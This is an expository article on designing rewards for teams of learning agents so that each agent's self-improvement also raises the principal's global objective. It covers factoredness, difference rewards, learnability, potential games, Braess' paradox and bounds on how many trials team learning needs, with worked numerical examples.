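# Designing agent rewards so that individual improvement never hurts the principal

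## Background: many agents, one principal and three ways to reward them

A team of learning agents can work for a single person or organisation, called the principal. Rovers may work for a mission team, for example, or routers for the operator of a data network. Each agent learns by trying to increase a number, its reward, and someone has to decide what that number measures. Agents rewarded for their own output can all score well while the job as a whole goes badly. When all the agents learn from the team's result instead, each has trouble finding out what it contributed. Research on this problem began at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s. The aim is to find rewards under which an agent that improves its own score also improves the principal's result, and can tell which of its actions did so.

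### The setting

The principal is the person or group whose objective the agents serve. This global objective, G, is a function that scores what all the agents do together. For a data network, G might be total throughput, and for a team of rovers, it might be the scientific value of everything they observe. We use z for the behaviour of the whole team, z_i for the behaviour of agent i, and z_-i for the behaviour of everyone else. The team's score is G(z), and agent i controls only z_i.

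Each agent i also has an agent reward, g_i. In most of this work the agent is a reinforcement learning program, which acts, receives g_i, and shifts towards the actions that have brought higher g_i before. The NASA papers call G the "world utility" and g_i the "private utility". The principal (or an engineer on the principal's behalf) picks the g_i, the agents then find their own z_i, and the principal gets the resulting G. Tumer and Wolpert call this an inverse problem in *A Survey of Collectives*. The designer of a team starts from the G that the principal wants and looks for local rules that would produce it, whereas a biologist studying an ecosystem starts from the local rules and works out what the whole will do.

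A single central learner would need no separate rewards for each agent, and it is often the sensible choice for a system with a handful of parts, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Three agents that each choose among three sites have 27 joint choices, and a hundred such agents have about 5 × 10^47. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, argued for using many small learners because the space of policies for a large system is too big for one learner to search. Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, add practical reasons. A steering command from Earth can reach a Mars rover minutes too late, and a central controller that breaks down can stop the whole team.

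The same question has since come up for teams of language-model agents. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes teams in which one agent drafts, another executes and a third checks, and all of them have to learn from the single outcome of a long run. *COSAC* (2026) trains such teams on science questions and programming tasks.

### Three agents and three sites

Suppose three agents each visit one site. Site A is worth 10, site B is worth 6 and site C is worth 4, and each site counts once however many agents visit it. G is highest, at 20, when each agent visits a different site. If all three start at A, G is 10 and two of the visits add nothing.

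Now agent 3 moves to B while agents 1 and 2 stay where they are. This is a unilateral change: one agent's behaviour changes and everyone else's stays fixed. G rises from 10 to 16. Whether agent 3 has any reason to make the move depends on its reward, and there are three candidates:

- The team reward is G itself, given to every agent. It rises from 10 to 16.
- The local reward is the value of the site that the agent visited. It falls from 10 to 6.
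- The difference reward is G minus what G would have been without agent 3, or D_3 = G(z) − G(z_-3). At A it is 10 − 10 = 0, because the others cover A anyway. At B it is 16 − 10 = 6.

With agents 1 and 2 at A throughout, agent 3's options look like this:

| Agent 3 visits | G, and so the team reward | Local reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 14 | 4 | 4 |

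The principal would rank agent 3's options B, C, A, from best to worst. The team reward and the difference reward give the same ranking. The local reward ranks A first, although A is the worst option for the principal.

Under the local reward, all three agents stay at A for good. Each collects 10, the highest local reward available, so the rewards add up to 30 while the principal gets 10. The local reward is easy to learn from because agent 3's reward depends only on its own choice. One visit to each site is enough to learn which gives the highest reward, so agent 3 quickly learns to make the wrong choice for the principal. Yliniemi and colleagues make the same point with a rover rewarded for photographing interesting rocks: a team could bring home hundreds of pictures of one rock and score as well as a team with pictures of hundreds of different rocks. In their simulation, several low-value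 sites lay on the left of the map and a single high-value site on the right. Rovers on the local reward lost reward by crossing the ground in between, though one of them had to cross it for the team to do well.

The team reward is the principal's own score, so it can't conflict with the principal's interests. But it also changes when other agents move, which can hide the effect of an agent's own move. For example, when agents 1 and 3 are at A and agent 2 is at B, G is 16. In the next round, agent 3 tries C, which adds 4, while agent 2 moves back to A, which subtracts 6. The team reward drops from 16 to 14, and agent 3 knows only that it tried C and its reward went down.

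Accidents like this average out after a while with three agents, but with a hundred they make up most of the reward signal each agent receives. Yliniemi and colleagues point out that if the agents' contributions add up, each of a hundred agents is responsible for about 1 percent of its reward. An agent that does nothing may get a higher reward because the others have found something useful, and so learn to keep doing nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model teams, where a shared reward updates every agent as if all had contributed equally, even when one of them does most of the work.

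With the difference reward, the same unlucky round raises agent 3's reward by the value of site C, whatever agent 2 was doing. Before the round, G is 16 with or without agent 3, so D_3 is 0. Afterwards, G is 14 with agent 3 at C and 10 without it, so D_3 is 4. The subtracted term depends only on the other agents, so when agent 3 alone changes its action, D_3 and G change by the same amount.

An agent's difference reward can still depend on what other agents do. If agent 3 is alone at B and agent 2 joins it, D_3 falls from 6 to 0 although agent 3 never moved. The difference reward removes only the effect of agents whose work doesn't overlap with agent 3's. Computing it also requires working out what G would have been without agent 3, a situation that never happened. This is simple arithmetic with three sites, but in other systems it can be the hard part.

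### Two demands on a reward

The example separates two properties that a principal needs in an agent's reward. The first, which the NASA group called factoredness, is that anything an agent does to raise its own reward also raises G. The team reward and the difference reward have this property, but the local reward doesn't. The second, learnability, is that the agent can see its own effect on its reward through the noise that the other agents make. The local reward has this in full, the difference reward has a good deal of it, and the team reward has less as the team grows. These are informal versions of exact definitions. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, say that the two properties typically conflict, because a reward that accounts for whether an agent's actions interfere with those of others is complicated, and a complicated reward is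 hard to learn from.

Stock options are a familiar example of a reward that is roughly factored but often not very learnable. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer compare G to a company's bottom line, the agents to its employees and the agent rewards to their pay. An employee with stock options gains when the company gains, so the pay is factored, at least roughly. In a small company, the employee may also notice the connection between their work and the share price. In a very large one, the price moves every day for reasons unrelated to any one person's work, so the incentive is too weak to guide what the employee does. Wolpert and Tumer observe that options tend to work better in small companies than in large ones, as learnability would predict, but they offer this as an illustration and give no figures. A sales commission would be the local reward.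 It clearly links effort to pay, but it also rewards a salesperson for taking a customer from a colleague.

### Choosing rewards instead of modelling the system

The NASA group called its programme COllective INtelligence, or COIN. One of its early papers, *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic* (Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, 1998), addressed internet routing, where sensible local behaviour was already known to cause problems. Routers commonly send packets along whichever path is quickest for those packets, without accounting for the delay this causes for traffic from elsewhere.

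How bad this can get is clear from a road example in Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, a paper that first came out in a journal in 2002. Six drivers travel between two towns by two equally good routes. They split three and three, and each trip costs 83 units. Then a cheap new road opens that links the two routes. A driver alone on the network could now make the trip for 31 units instead of 61. But when all six drivers look for their own cheapest path they settle two to each of the three available paths, the paths share their most congestible stretches, and every trip costs 92. The new road has made everyone worse off, and no driver can do better by switching. (This is Braess' paradox.)

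In Wolpert and colleagues' 1998 simulations of two small networks, routers that followed shortest paths with full knowledge of recent loads did about 12.5 percent worse than the optimum. Routers with the same knowledge and a difference reward reached the optimum. Routers that had to estimate that reward from local observations still beat the fully informed shortest-path routers.

An engineer could try to get the same result by modelling the whole network and tuning the routers by hand until they stopped obstructing each other. This was the usual approach to large distributed systems, but Wolpert and Tumer objected in their 1999 survey that it takes a great deal of labour and often produces systems that fail when conditions change. They asked instead how to choose the agents' rewards "without any detailed modeling of the overall system" so that G is reliably high. This approach assumes that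 the learners are fairly good at increasing whatever reward they are given. If they are, the designer can leave the details of behaviour to them and work only on the rewards.

Economists had long studied a similar problem in mechanism design, which looks for rules that lead self-interested people to a good joint outcome. But people already have their own wants, and a rule can only add incentives to them. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) gives the example of insider-trading law, which leaves the trader's desire for money unchanged and adds the risk of prosecution. People also hide what they want, so much of mechanism design, such as auction design, is about getting them to reveal it honestly. The designer of a software agent has neither problem and can write g_i from scratch. The designer does need G, which the theory takes as given. In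 the engineering problems the NASA group had in mind, the task supplied G, for example as throughput or scientific data.

In an early test, described in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer compared three rewards on a variant of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when packed. In one version, only one night counted towards G, and the total enjoyment with y agents present that night was 7y·e^(−y/6). This total peaks at about 15.5 with six agents and falls to about 15.3 with seven.

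One of the rewards divided the night's enjoyment equally among those present. It is similar to the local reward, except that it depends on the size of the crowd. With this reward, the seventh agent still gets about 2.2, compared with nothing on any other night, so it attends, as does every agent after it. With the difference reward, the seventh agent gets about −0.2 and does better by choosing another night.

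The results of the runs, which used 168 agents, were as expected. With equal shares, G got worse as the agents learned. The agents reached the optimum with both the difference reward and the team reward, but the team reward took 1,250 simulated weeks, more than four times as long as the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, the team reward took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as the difference reward.

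The difference reward does not always perform best. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which regional agents pass their output to a global agent that combines the findings. Its difference reward compared the finished report with the one the global agent produced without one regional agent's output, and it led to slightly worse clinical scores than a plain team reward. According to the paper, the global agent had to work from an unfamiliar, incomplete input and could partly make up for the gap, so the difference reward measured these effects as well as the missing agent's contribution.

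## Factoredness: the condition that rules out harmful self-improvement

The exact definition of factoredness compares two states of the team that differ only in what agent i does. Call them (z_i, z_-i) and (z_i′, z_-i). The reward g_i is factored with respect to G if every such pair satisfies

sgn[g_i(z_i, z_-i) − g_i(z_i′, z_-i)] = sgn[G(z_i, z_-i) − G(z_i′, z_-i)].

The function sgn keeps only the sign of a number (plus, minus or zero), so the condition requires g_i and G to both rise, both fall or both stay the same when only agent i changes. Wolpert and Tumer gave the condition in this form in their 1999 survey, and *COSAC* uses the same form for teams of language models. The condition doesn't restrict the relative size of the changes, so a change that adds 1 to G may add 1,000 to the agent's reward.

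The zero case makes the condition slightly stricter than necessary. A reward with a small bonus for a change that leaves G unchanged isn't factored, even though the bonus does the principal no direct harm.

When events unfold over time, "everyone else stays fixed" can mean two things. In Wolpert and Tumer's version, z is a whole history. Agent i's state changes at one moment, while the past and the other agents' states at that moment stay the same, and the others may then react to the change. In *COSAC*, agents act in turn, and the condition holds all the teammates' actions fixed, even those of agents that act later and would have seen the change. A new draft might therefore count as an improvement even if the agent that checks it would have reacted badly. The credit that *COSAC* computes for each agent, however, does average over these later reactions. The two versions agree when all the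 agents act at once, as in the three-site example.

### The three rewards, case by case

In that example, sites A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 4, and each counts once. The earlier comparison covered only the case with agents 1 and 2 both at A. The sign condition has to hold wherever they are:

| Agents 1 and 2 at | G with agent 3 at A, B, C | Difference reward at A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 10, 16, 14 | 0, 6, 4 |
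| A and B | 16, 16, 20 | 0, 0, 4 |
| A and C | 14, 20, 14 | 0, 6, 0 |
| B and B | 16, 6, 10 | 10, 0, 4 |
| B and C | 20, 10, 10 | 10, 0, 0 |
| C and C | 14, 10, 4 | 10, 6, 0 |

The team reward is G, so it passes automatically. The difference reward passes because, within each row, it is G minus a constant, the value of the sites that the other two agents cover. Subtracting a constant changes neither the order nor the ties. Here the difference reward is the value of agent 3's site if agent 3 is alone there and zero otherwise. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that when the values of the covered items add up, an agent's marginal contribution is the total value of the items that it alone secures.

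The local reward is 10, 6, 4 in every row, and it matches G's ranking only in the last one. With the others at A and B it gets every comparison wrong. Counting all nine ways to place agents 1 and 2, and three pairs of sites for agent 3 to choose between, the local reward agrees with G in 12 of 27 comparisons. (Such a share is a reward's degree of factoredness.)

### What every factored reward looks like

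Going through every case is hopeless in a large system. Wolpert and Tumer's Theorem 1 gives a shortcut, because it describes all the factored rewards at once. A reward is factored exactly when it has the form

g_i(z) = Φ_i(z_-i, G(z)),

where Φ_i is some function that strictly increases in G. In words, agent i's own behaviour may affect its reward only by way of G, while the behaviour of the others can enter in any way at all.

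The proof goes in two directions.

- **From the formula to factoredness.** Hold z_-i fixed. Then g_i depends on nothing but G, and it strictly increases in G. Whatever agent i does, its reward goes up when G goes up, down when G goes down, and nowhere when G doesn't move. That is the sign condition.
- **From factoredness to the formula.** Hold z_-i fixed again, and take two behaviours of agent i that give the same G. By the sign condition they also give the same g_i. So anyone who knows z_-i and the value of G can work out g_i without knowing what agent i did, and we can define Φ_i(z_-i, v) as the reward that agent i gets when G equals v. If agent i can reach both v and a larger value v′, the sign condition makes the reward at v′ larger, so Φ_i strictly increases. Values of G that agent i can't reach never come up.

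The theorem makes it easy to write down factored rewards. G itself is one, and so is G minus any baseline that depends only on what the other agents do. G³ is also factored, as is √G if G is never negative. A designer could also multiply G by a positive number that depends only on what the other agents do. The rewards don't have to add up to G, and each agent can have a different one.

The theorem also gives a quick way to reject a reward. With agents 1 and 2 at A and B, G is 16 whether agent 3 visits A or B, but the local reward is 10 at A and 6 at B. No function of z_-i and G can return both 10 and 6 for the same inputs, so the local reward isn't factored.

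Wolpert and Tumer connect factoredness to how good the learners are. They score an agent by the share of its possible behaviours that would have earned it no more than the one it chose, given what everyone else did, and they call this score its intelligence. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are at A and agent 3 goes there too. On the local reward, agent 3 scores 1, since no other site would give it a higher reward. On G it scores 1/3, because both other sites would have been better for the principal, and it scores 1/3 on the difference reward too. Under a factored reward, an agent's score on its own reward always equals its score on G. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 2003) defines a factored system by this equality. So, for given behaviour by the other agents, a learner that does better on its own reward also does better for the principal.

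### Why it isn't enough that shared gains help the principal

A weaker condition, which Wolpert and Tumer call weak triviality, can look as good as factoredness. It requires that if no agent's reward is lower in one state than in another, G is no lower either. This always holds when G is the sum of the agents' rewards, which may be why it seems a natural requirement.

Their counterexample is road traffic without controls. Each driver's reward is how quickly they reach their destination, and G is the sum of these rewards. If all the drivers arrive sooner, G increases, so the system is weakly trivial. But drivers who each pursue the fastest trip still end up in jams, as happens on rush-hour freeways with no carpool lanes or metering lights.

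The six drivers of Braess' paradox show how this happens, move by move. Each of the two routes has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 units of time for every car on it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 units plus 1 for every car. The new road links the two narrow stretches and takes 10 units plus 1 for every car.

1. At first three drivers take each route. Everyone pays 83, and the total is 498.
2. One driver leaves the first route for the new road and pays 81. The two drivers who stay on that route now pay 82. The three on the other route have a fourth car on their narrow stretch and pay 93. The total is 524.
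3. One of those three switches as well, which cuts that driver's cost from 93 to 92. Now all six drivers pay 92, and the total is 552.

Each driver gained at the moment of switching, but after two switches everyone was worse off than at the start. Weak triviality covers only changes in which nobody loses, so it doesn't apply to either switch, each of which helped some drivers and hurt others. A driver looking for a quicker trip has no particular reason to choose changes that hurt nobody. The sign condition does apply to the switches the drivers made. Under a difference reward, the first switch would have lowered the driver's reward by 26 units, the full increase in the total, instead of raising it by 2.

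Wolpert and colleagues rejected the weaker condition for the same reason in their paper on the bar problem, and pointed out that a system can satisfy it and still move quickly to a *minimum* of G.

Weak triviality is good enough in some markets, though. Suppose that each trader's reward depends only on the goods it holds, that G rises with every trader's reward, and that enforceable contracts ensure each trade goes through as agreed. If traders accept only trades that benefit them, each trade raises both partners' rewards and leaves everyone else's unchanged. As Wolpert and Tumer note, G can't fall below its starting value in this kind of market. Drivers have no such contracts, and one driver can lengthen another's trip without their consent.

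### Other agents' rewards and joint changes

Factoredness protects the principal but not the other agents. In the version of the bar problem where only one night counts, total enjoyment G is about 14.4 with four agents present and 15.2 with five. When a fifth agent joins, it gets a difference reward of about 0.8, and G rises by the same amount, so the principal is better off. But the difference reward of each of the other four drops from about 1.6 to 0.8, because removing one agent from a crowd of five lowers G less than removing one from a crowd of four. Together the four lose about 3.2, roughly four times what the newcomer gains.

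Wolpert and Tumer say these side effects can be "arbitrarily adverse". This hardly matters for software agents, whose rewards exist only to steer behaviour. It would matter more in a firm, where the reward is somebody's pay and people can quit. A single agent with a separate reward for each period can likewise reduce its later rewards by increasing its current one. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, G puts much more weight on the present than on the future, so a person may increase G by living extravagantly now, even if that leaves them worse off later.

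The condition also doesn't cover joint changes. Suppose agent 1 is at A and agents 2 and 3 are at B, so that G is 16. Moving either agent 2 or agent 3 to C would raise G to 20, but moving both at once would leave B empty and lower G to 14. Wolpert and colleagues wrote that a factored system can have no tragedy of the commons. This is right for changes made one at a time, because no agent can gain by lowering G, but G can still fall when several agents change together.

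Their own version of the condition applies to groups of agents that share a reward, which they call subworlds. It covers any change within one group, including changes by several members at once, but not simultaneous changes in different groups.

### Potential games

Game theory has a nearly identical idea, the potential game, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1996. In a potential game, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. A weighted potential game is looser, because the payoff changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in the potential, and the multiple can differ between players. In an ordinal potential game, which is looser still, the payoff and the potential only have to move in the same direction.

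A factored system is therefore an ordinal potential game with G as its potential. Difference rewards make it an exact potential game, because the baseline cancels out when only one agent changes its action. *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter* (2013) describes how Arslan and colleagues used this in 2006 to turn distributed optimisation tasks into potential games.

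A system can have a potential without being factored, because the potential must also rank unilateral changes as G does. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, so the number of defectors is an exact potential. It is highest when both defect, but their combined payoff is then at its lowest, 2 compared with 10 when both cooperate. Being a potential game therefore doesn't help a principal who wants a high combined payoff. The road network also has a potential, as do all congestion games, but that potential isn't the total travel cost.

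Yildiz also shows how an exact potential can turn into an ordinal one. If the second player gets 2 instead of 1 when both defect, then defecting adds 1 to that player's payoff when the first player cooperates and 2 when the first player defects. The number of defectors still rises whenever a player's switch raises that player's own payoff, but not always by the same amount.

The link to potential games helps show where learning can end. Suppose each agent has finitely many behaviours, and the agents change one at a time, each only when the change raises its own reward. In a factored system every such step raises G, so the team can never return to an earlier state and the process must stop. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can raise its reward by changing alone. No single agent can raise G there either, though G may still be well below its maximum.

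### When agents go by average rewards

The comparisons so far have been between definite outcomes. Wolpert and Tumer's theory also treats the world as deterministic, putting everything that looks like chance into an extra "environment" node whose state is part of z_-i. But a learning agent seldom knows z_-i when it acts, so it goes by average rewards, which depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order. G, G³ and √G are therefore not interchangeable for such an agent, although Wolpert and Tumer say that only the order in which a reward ranks outcomes is of interest.

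Take √G as the reward. It strictly increases in G, so it is factored. Agent i has a risky option and a safe one. The risky option gives G = 121 if the rest of the world lands on "heads" and G = 0 on "tails", while the safe option gives 49 either way. On heads, the risky option is better for the principal and pays the agent more, 11 against 7. On tails, the safe option is better for both. The sign condition holds in each case. If heads and tails are equally likely, though, the averages disagree:

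| Option | Expected G | Expected reward √G |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| Safe | 49 | 7 |

Switching from the risky option to the safe one raises the agent's expected reward from 5.5 to 7 but lowers expected G from 60.5 to 49. (If the principal prefers the sure 49, G should include that caution.) The gamble is better for the principal whenever the chance of heads is above 49/121, or about 40 percent, but it is better for the agent only above 7/11, or about 64 percent. Between those two probabilities, switching to the safe option raises the agent's expected reward and hurts the principal.

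To get rid of this gap, the two break-even points have to coincide, and that narrows down the possible rewards a great deal.

1. Compare two behaviours of agent i. In the example, choosing the risky one changes G by +72 on heads and −49 on tails. The agent breaks even at the same odds as the principal only if its reward changes by +72w and −49w, for some positive number w. The same goes for any two situations in which G changes in opposite directions, so a single w applies across everything the others might do.
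2. Now add a third behaviour. The change from the first behaviour to the third is the change from the first to the second plus the change from the second to the third. If these had different values of w, their sum would not in general be a multiple of G's own change from the first to the third. So w has to be the same for every pair of behaviours.
3. Any change by agent i therefore changes g_i by w times the change in G. It follows that g_i − wG doesn't depend on agent i's behaviour at all, only on z_-i.

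The rewards that survive are those of the form

g_i(z) = w_i·G(z) + b_i(z_-i), with w_i > 0 constant.

These rewards work because, when we average over any distribution of the others' behaviour, the b_i term is the same for all of agent i's options, and the rest of the reward is a positive multiple of expected G.

*Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) proves the general result for finite games. Two payoff functions rank a player's strategies the same way under every belief about the other players exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the other players' strategies. The proof excludes some coincidental payoff values and assumes that no strategy is strictly dominated, meaning worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do. If one strategy always beats another, no belief can reverse their order, so the size of the payoff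 difference can vary without changing the ranking.

This form is much narrower than Theorem 1. It allows the team reward and every difference reward, but excludes √G, G³, and rewards that multiply G by a number that depends on the others. For example, a reward of G on heads and 3G on tails is factored, but choosing the gamble changes it by +72 on heads or −147 on tails, so at even odds the agent turns down a gamble that the principal would want. An ordinal potential is no longer enough, and the system has to be a weighted potential game with G as its potential.

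Morris and Ui found that a wider range of rewards would work if agents always picked their best option. In one of their examples, a player has two ambitious strategies and a third that always pays zero. Doubling every payoff of one ambitious strategy never changes which of the three is best, because an ambitious strategy that pays more than zero also pays more than the other ambitious one. But the doubling changes how the two ambitious strategies compare. An agent that learns by trial and error may well have to choose between two options when neither is the best, so the stricter condition is safer to design for.

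Within the stricter form, the choice of baseline makes no difference to an agent that knows its expected rewards exactly. Piliouras and colleagues note that two games have the same equilibria if they differ only by a shared positive multiplier and by terms that depend only on the other players' strategies. Learning also follows the same paths in both games under the replicator dynamic, a standard model of gradual learning. If each agent has a different multiplier, the equilibria stay the same but the paths can diverge. The team reward and the difference reward are therefore equivalent for such ideal learners. The agents in the bar problem learned several times faster from the difference reward because they had to estimate their rewards from experience while the other agents were also changing.

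## Learnability: whether an agent can see its own effect

Learnability is the NASA group's measure of what separates two rewards that rank an agent's options in the same way but differ in how fast the agent learns from them, as the team reward and the difference reward did in the bar problem. It compares how much an agent's reward responds to the agent with how much it responds to everyone else:

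learnability = (average change in g_i when agent i behaves differently) / (average change in g_i when all the others behave differently).

The numerator is the signal and the denominator is the noise. Both averages ignore the direction of the changes. Wolpert and Tumer measure the changes from one actual state of the team, so learnability can vary from state to state.

In the three-site example, suppose agents 1 and 2 are at A and agent 3 is at B, and treat every alternative as equally likely. Agent 3 has three options, and the other two agents together have nine possible placements.

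| Reward | Average change when agent 3 moves | Average change when agents 1 and 2 move | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 2.67 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Difference | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.8 |
| Local | 2 | 0 | infinite |

The team reward and the difference reward have the same signal. The difference reward just has less noise, and with three agents the gain is small. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes no difference to its learnability, since the signal and the noise grow together. (If a reward is flat across all of an agent's options, there is no signal to find.)

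When behaviour varies continuously, the ratio can use slopes instead of average changes. Its value then depends on the units in which we measure behaviour, so it is only meaningful for comparing two rewards at the same state. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) made this comparison for the bar problem in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* and found the difference reward about 11 times as learnable as the team reward. The actual gap in learning time was smaller than that when one night counted and much larger when all seven did, so learnability correctly predicted which reward would be faster, but poorly predicted how much faster.

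### From learnability to good choices

The designer wants each agent to have high intelligence, which Wolpert and Tumer define as the share of the agent's options that would have earned it no more than the one it chose. But even someone who knows the learning program in detail will find it hard to predict how intelligent a given learner will be with a given reward. They therefore use learnability as a stand-in that needs little knowledge of the program. They don't expect it to capture everything that makes learning hard, such as a very large number of options.

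Noise makes it harder for an agent to learn from past rounds, and it also leaves the agent unsure which option is best in the current one. Suppose agents 1 and 2 pick their sites at random, and agent 3 has learned its average difference rewards exactly. They are 4.4 at A, 2.7 at B and 1.8 at C, so it goes to A. If the other two are also at A, this is the worst of its three options, and its intelligence in that round is 1/3. Its intelligence averages 7/9 over all nine placements of the other two, and further practice will not improve it.

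In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) makes the same point about an ideal Bayesian learner, one that makes the best possible use of its information. Agent 3 could score 1 in every round if it could see where the others are heading. Wolpert and Tumer count this kind of extra information as a reduction in noise.

In later work they turned the ratio upside down and called the result opacity, which is noise divided by signal. A local reward has an opacity of zero. They connected opacity to intelligence with a bound:

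expected intelligence ≤ 1 − K, where K ≤ expected opacity.

If expected opacity is close to zero, K can't be much above zero, so the bound allows the agent to reach an intelligence near 1. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for success. For example, an agent on the local reward that has so far tried only site C has an opacity of zero but an intelligence of 1/3.

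An opaque reward makes an agent's best option hard to find, but the bound doesn't prove that the agent must do badly. K can be small even when opacity is large. An agent that already knows its best option scores 1 however noisy its reward is.

To show that a more learnable reward produces better choices, we need an assumption about the learner, since a perverse enough program could do worse with clearer information. Wolpert tries to assume as little as possible. The main premise is roughly that if the agent's information separates the rewards of every pair of options more clearly, in the right direction, its choices get no worse on average. A further premise is that if a new reward would separate the options better on data the agent collected under the old reward, it should separate them at least as well on data collected under the new one.

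Under these premises and some conditions on how the two rewards are distributed, the more learnable reward gives higher expected intelligence if the designer scales it properly. The scale matters because many learning programs explore less when the gaps between rewards are larger. The premises are assumptions about reasonable learners, and Wolpert argues for them without claiming that every program satisfies them.

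In the theory, Tumer and Wolpert use a slightly different formula, which divides the difference between two actions' average rewards by the typical spread of the reward around those averages. This version makes it easy to calculate how many trials an agent needs.

### What a team reward costs in trials

Suppose each of N agents has two actions. One adds 1 to G and the other subtracts 1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. All the agents choose at random while they learn.

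When agent i switches action, G changes by 2. The sum of the other agents' contributions has mean zero and standard deviation √(N − 1). For a team of 100, that standard deviation is about 10, five times the effect of the agent's own switch.

1. The agent tries each action n times and compares the average team rewards. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2(N − 1)/n).
2. The true difference is 2. For this to be two standard errors, n has to be 2(N − 1).
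3. With 100 agents, that makes 198 trials of each action. With 1,000 agents, it makes 1,998.

If the reward contains only the agent's own term, one trial of each action is enough. In Tumer and Wolpert's version, the team reward for N agents has a learnability of 2/√(N − 1), which is about 0.20 with 100 agents and 0.06 with 1,000. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of learnability, so halving learnability quadruples the trials.

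Even then, the two averages come out in the wrong order about 2 percent of the time, so around two agents in a team of 100 would settle on the wrong action.

All the agents can learn from the same rounds, so the team of 100 needs about 396 rounds. If the agents instead take turns, with one switching actions while the others keep theirs fixed, the noise disappears and a single switch shows which action is better. The team then needs 101 rounds, one to start with and one for each agent. But this number still grows linearly with the size of the team.

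Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no method can get around this growth entirely. They consider any learning algorithm that sees only the global reward, even one that controls all n agents centrally and remembers every trial. For each such algorithm there is a problem on which it needs at least

(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials to reliably reach more than 95 percent of the best possible score. The problem is about as simple as a team problem can be. Each agent acts once and has one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0. The global reward is the average over all the agents.

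The proof counts how much an algorithm can find out.

1. Decide each agent's right action by tossing a coin.
2. Each trial reveals only how many agents chose correctly, which is one of n + 1 numbers. After m trials there are at most (n + 1)^m possible records, so the algorithm can end up with at most that many different answers.
3. Any one answer, fixed in advance, gets about half the agents right. The chance that it gets at least 90 percent right is no more than e^(−0.32n).
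4. The chance that at least one of the possible answers is this good is therefore no more than (n + 1)^m · e^(−0.32n). If m is below the bound, this is less than 1/4, and there must be some pattern of coin tosses on which the algorithm falls short.

The bound is 7 trials for 100 agents and 47 for 1,000, far fewer than the simple averaging learner needs. Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, where they say learning might take on the order of 100,000 days. That figure leaves out the formula's constant and logarithm. With them included, the formula guarantees only that learning takes at least about 2,780 days, which is more than seven years. This is a worst-case result, and a team in which only a few agents matter could learn much faster.

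If the algorithm can see each agent's local reward, Bagnell and Ng show that the number of trials need grow only with the logarithm of n. This result has conditions of its own:

- Each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours, and the algorithm knows which ones.
- The agents explore in a way that visits every local situation often enough.
- The total reward is the sum of the local rewards, up to a constant factor.

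Each trial then gives separate evidence about every agent. The amount needed per agent hardly depends on team size, and the logarithm accounts for the extra certainty needed to get all n estimates right at once.

In this result, the algorithm uses the local rewards only as data for building a model of the whole system, then searches for the joint behaviour with the highest *total* reward. So no agent pursues its own local reward at the team's expense, as the agents at site A did. This requires heavy computation, though Bagnell and Ng consider that much better than needing huge amounts of real experience.

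In another experiment, agents decided which machines to reboot in a ring of computers that fail at random and are more likely to fail when a neighbour has failed. The agents learned much faster when they pursued local rewards directly than when they pursued the global reward, but their joint behaviour was not guaranteed to be the best possible.

In another of Bagnell and Ng's demonstrations, the rewards themselves are random. Each of 400 agents has a right action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a wrong action that does so with probability 0.2. By the two-standard-error rule, an agent that sees its own reward needs about four trials of each action to tell which is right. If it sees only the total reward while the other agents choose at random, it needs about 2,220 of each.

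### The same noise in current systems

The factor N − 1 also appears in policy-gradient learning, a standard method that makes an action more likely when good sampled results follow it. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) splits the variance of each agent's learning signal into two parts, one from the agent's own exploration and one from the other N − 1 agents. The second part dominates as the team grows. To keep the error constant, the number of samples per update has to grow roughly in proportion to team size. The paper confirmed this linear growth in a congestion game.

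For small teams, the noise may not matter much. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) trained teams of language-model agents with a shared reward and with alternatives designed to be less noisy. With three agents, the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as one of these alternatives, a hybrid signal. The hybrid brought no benefit, as accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward and by 3.3 with the hybrid.

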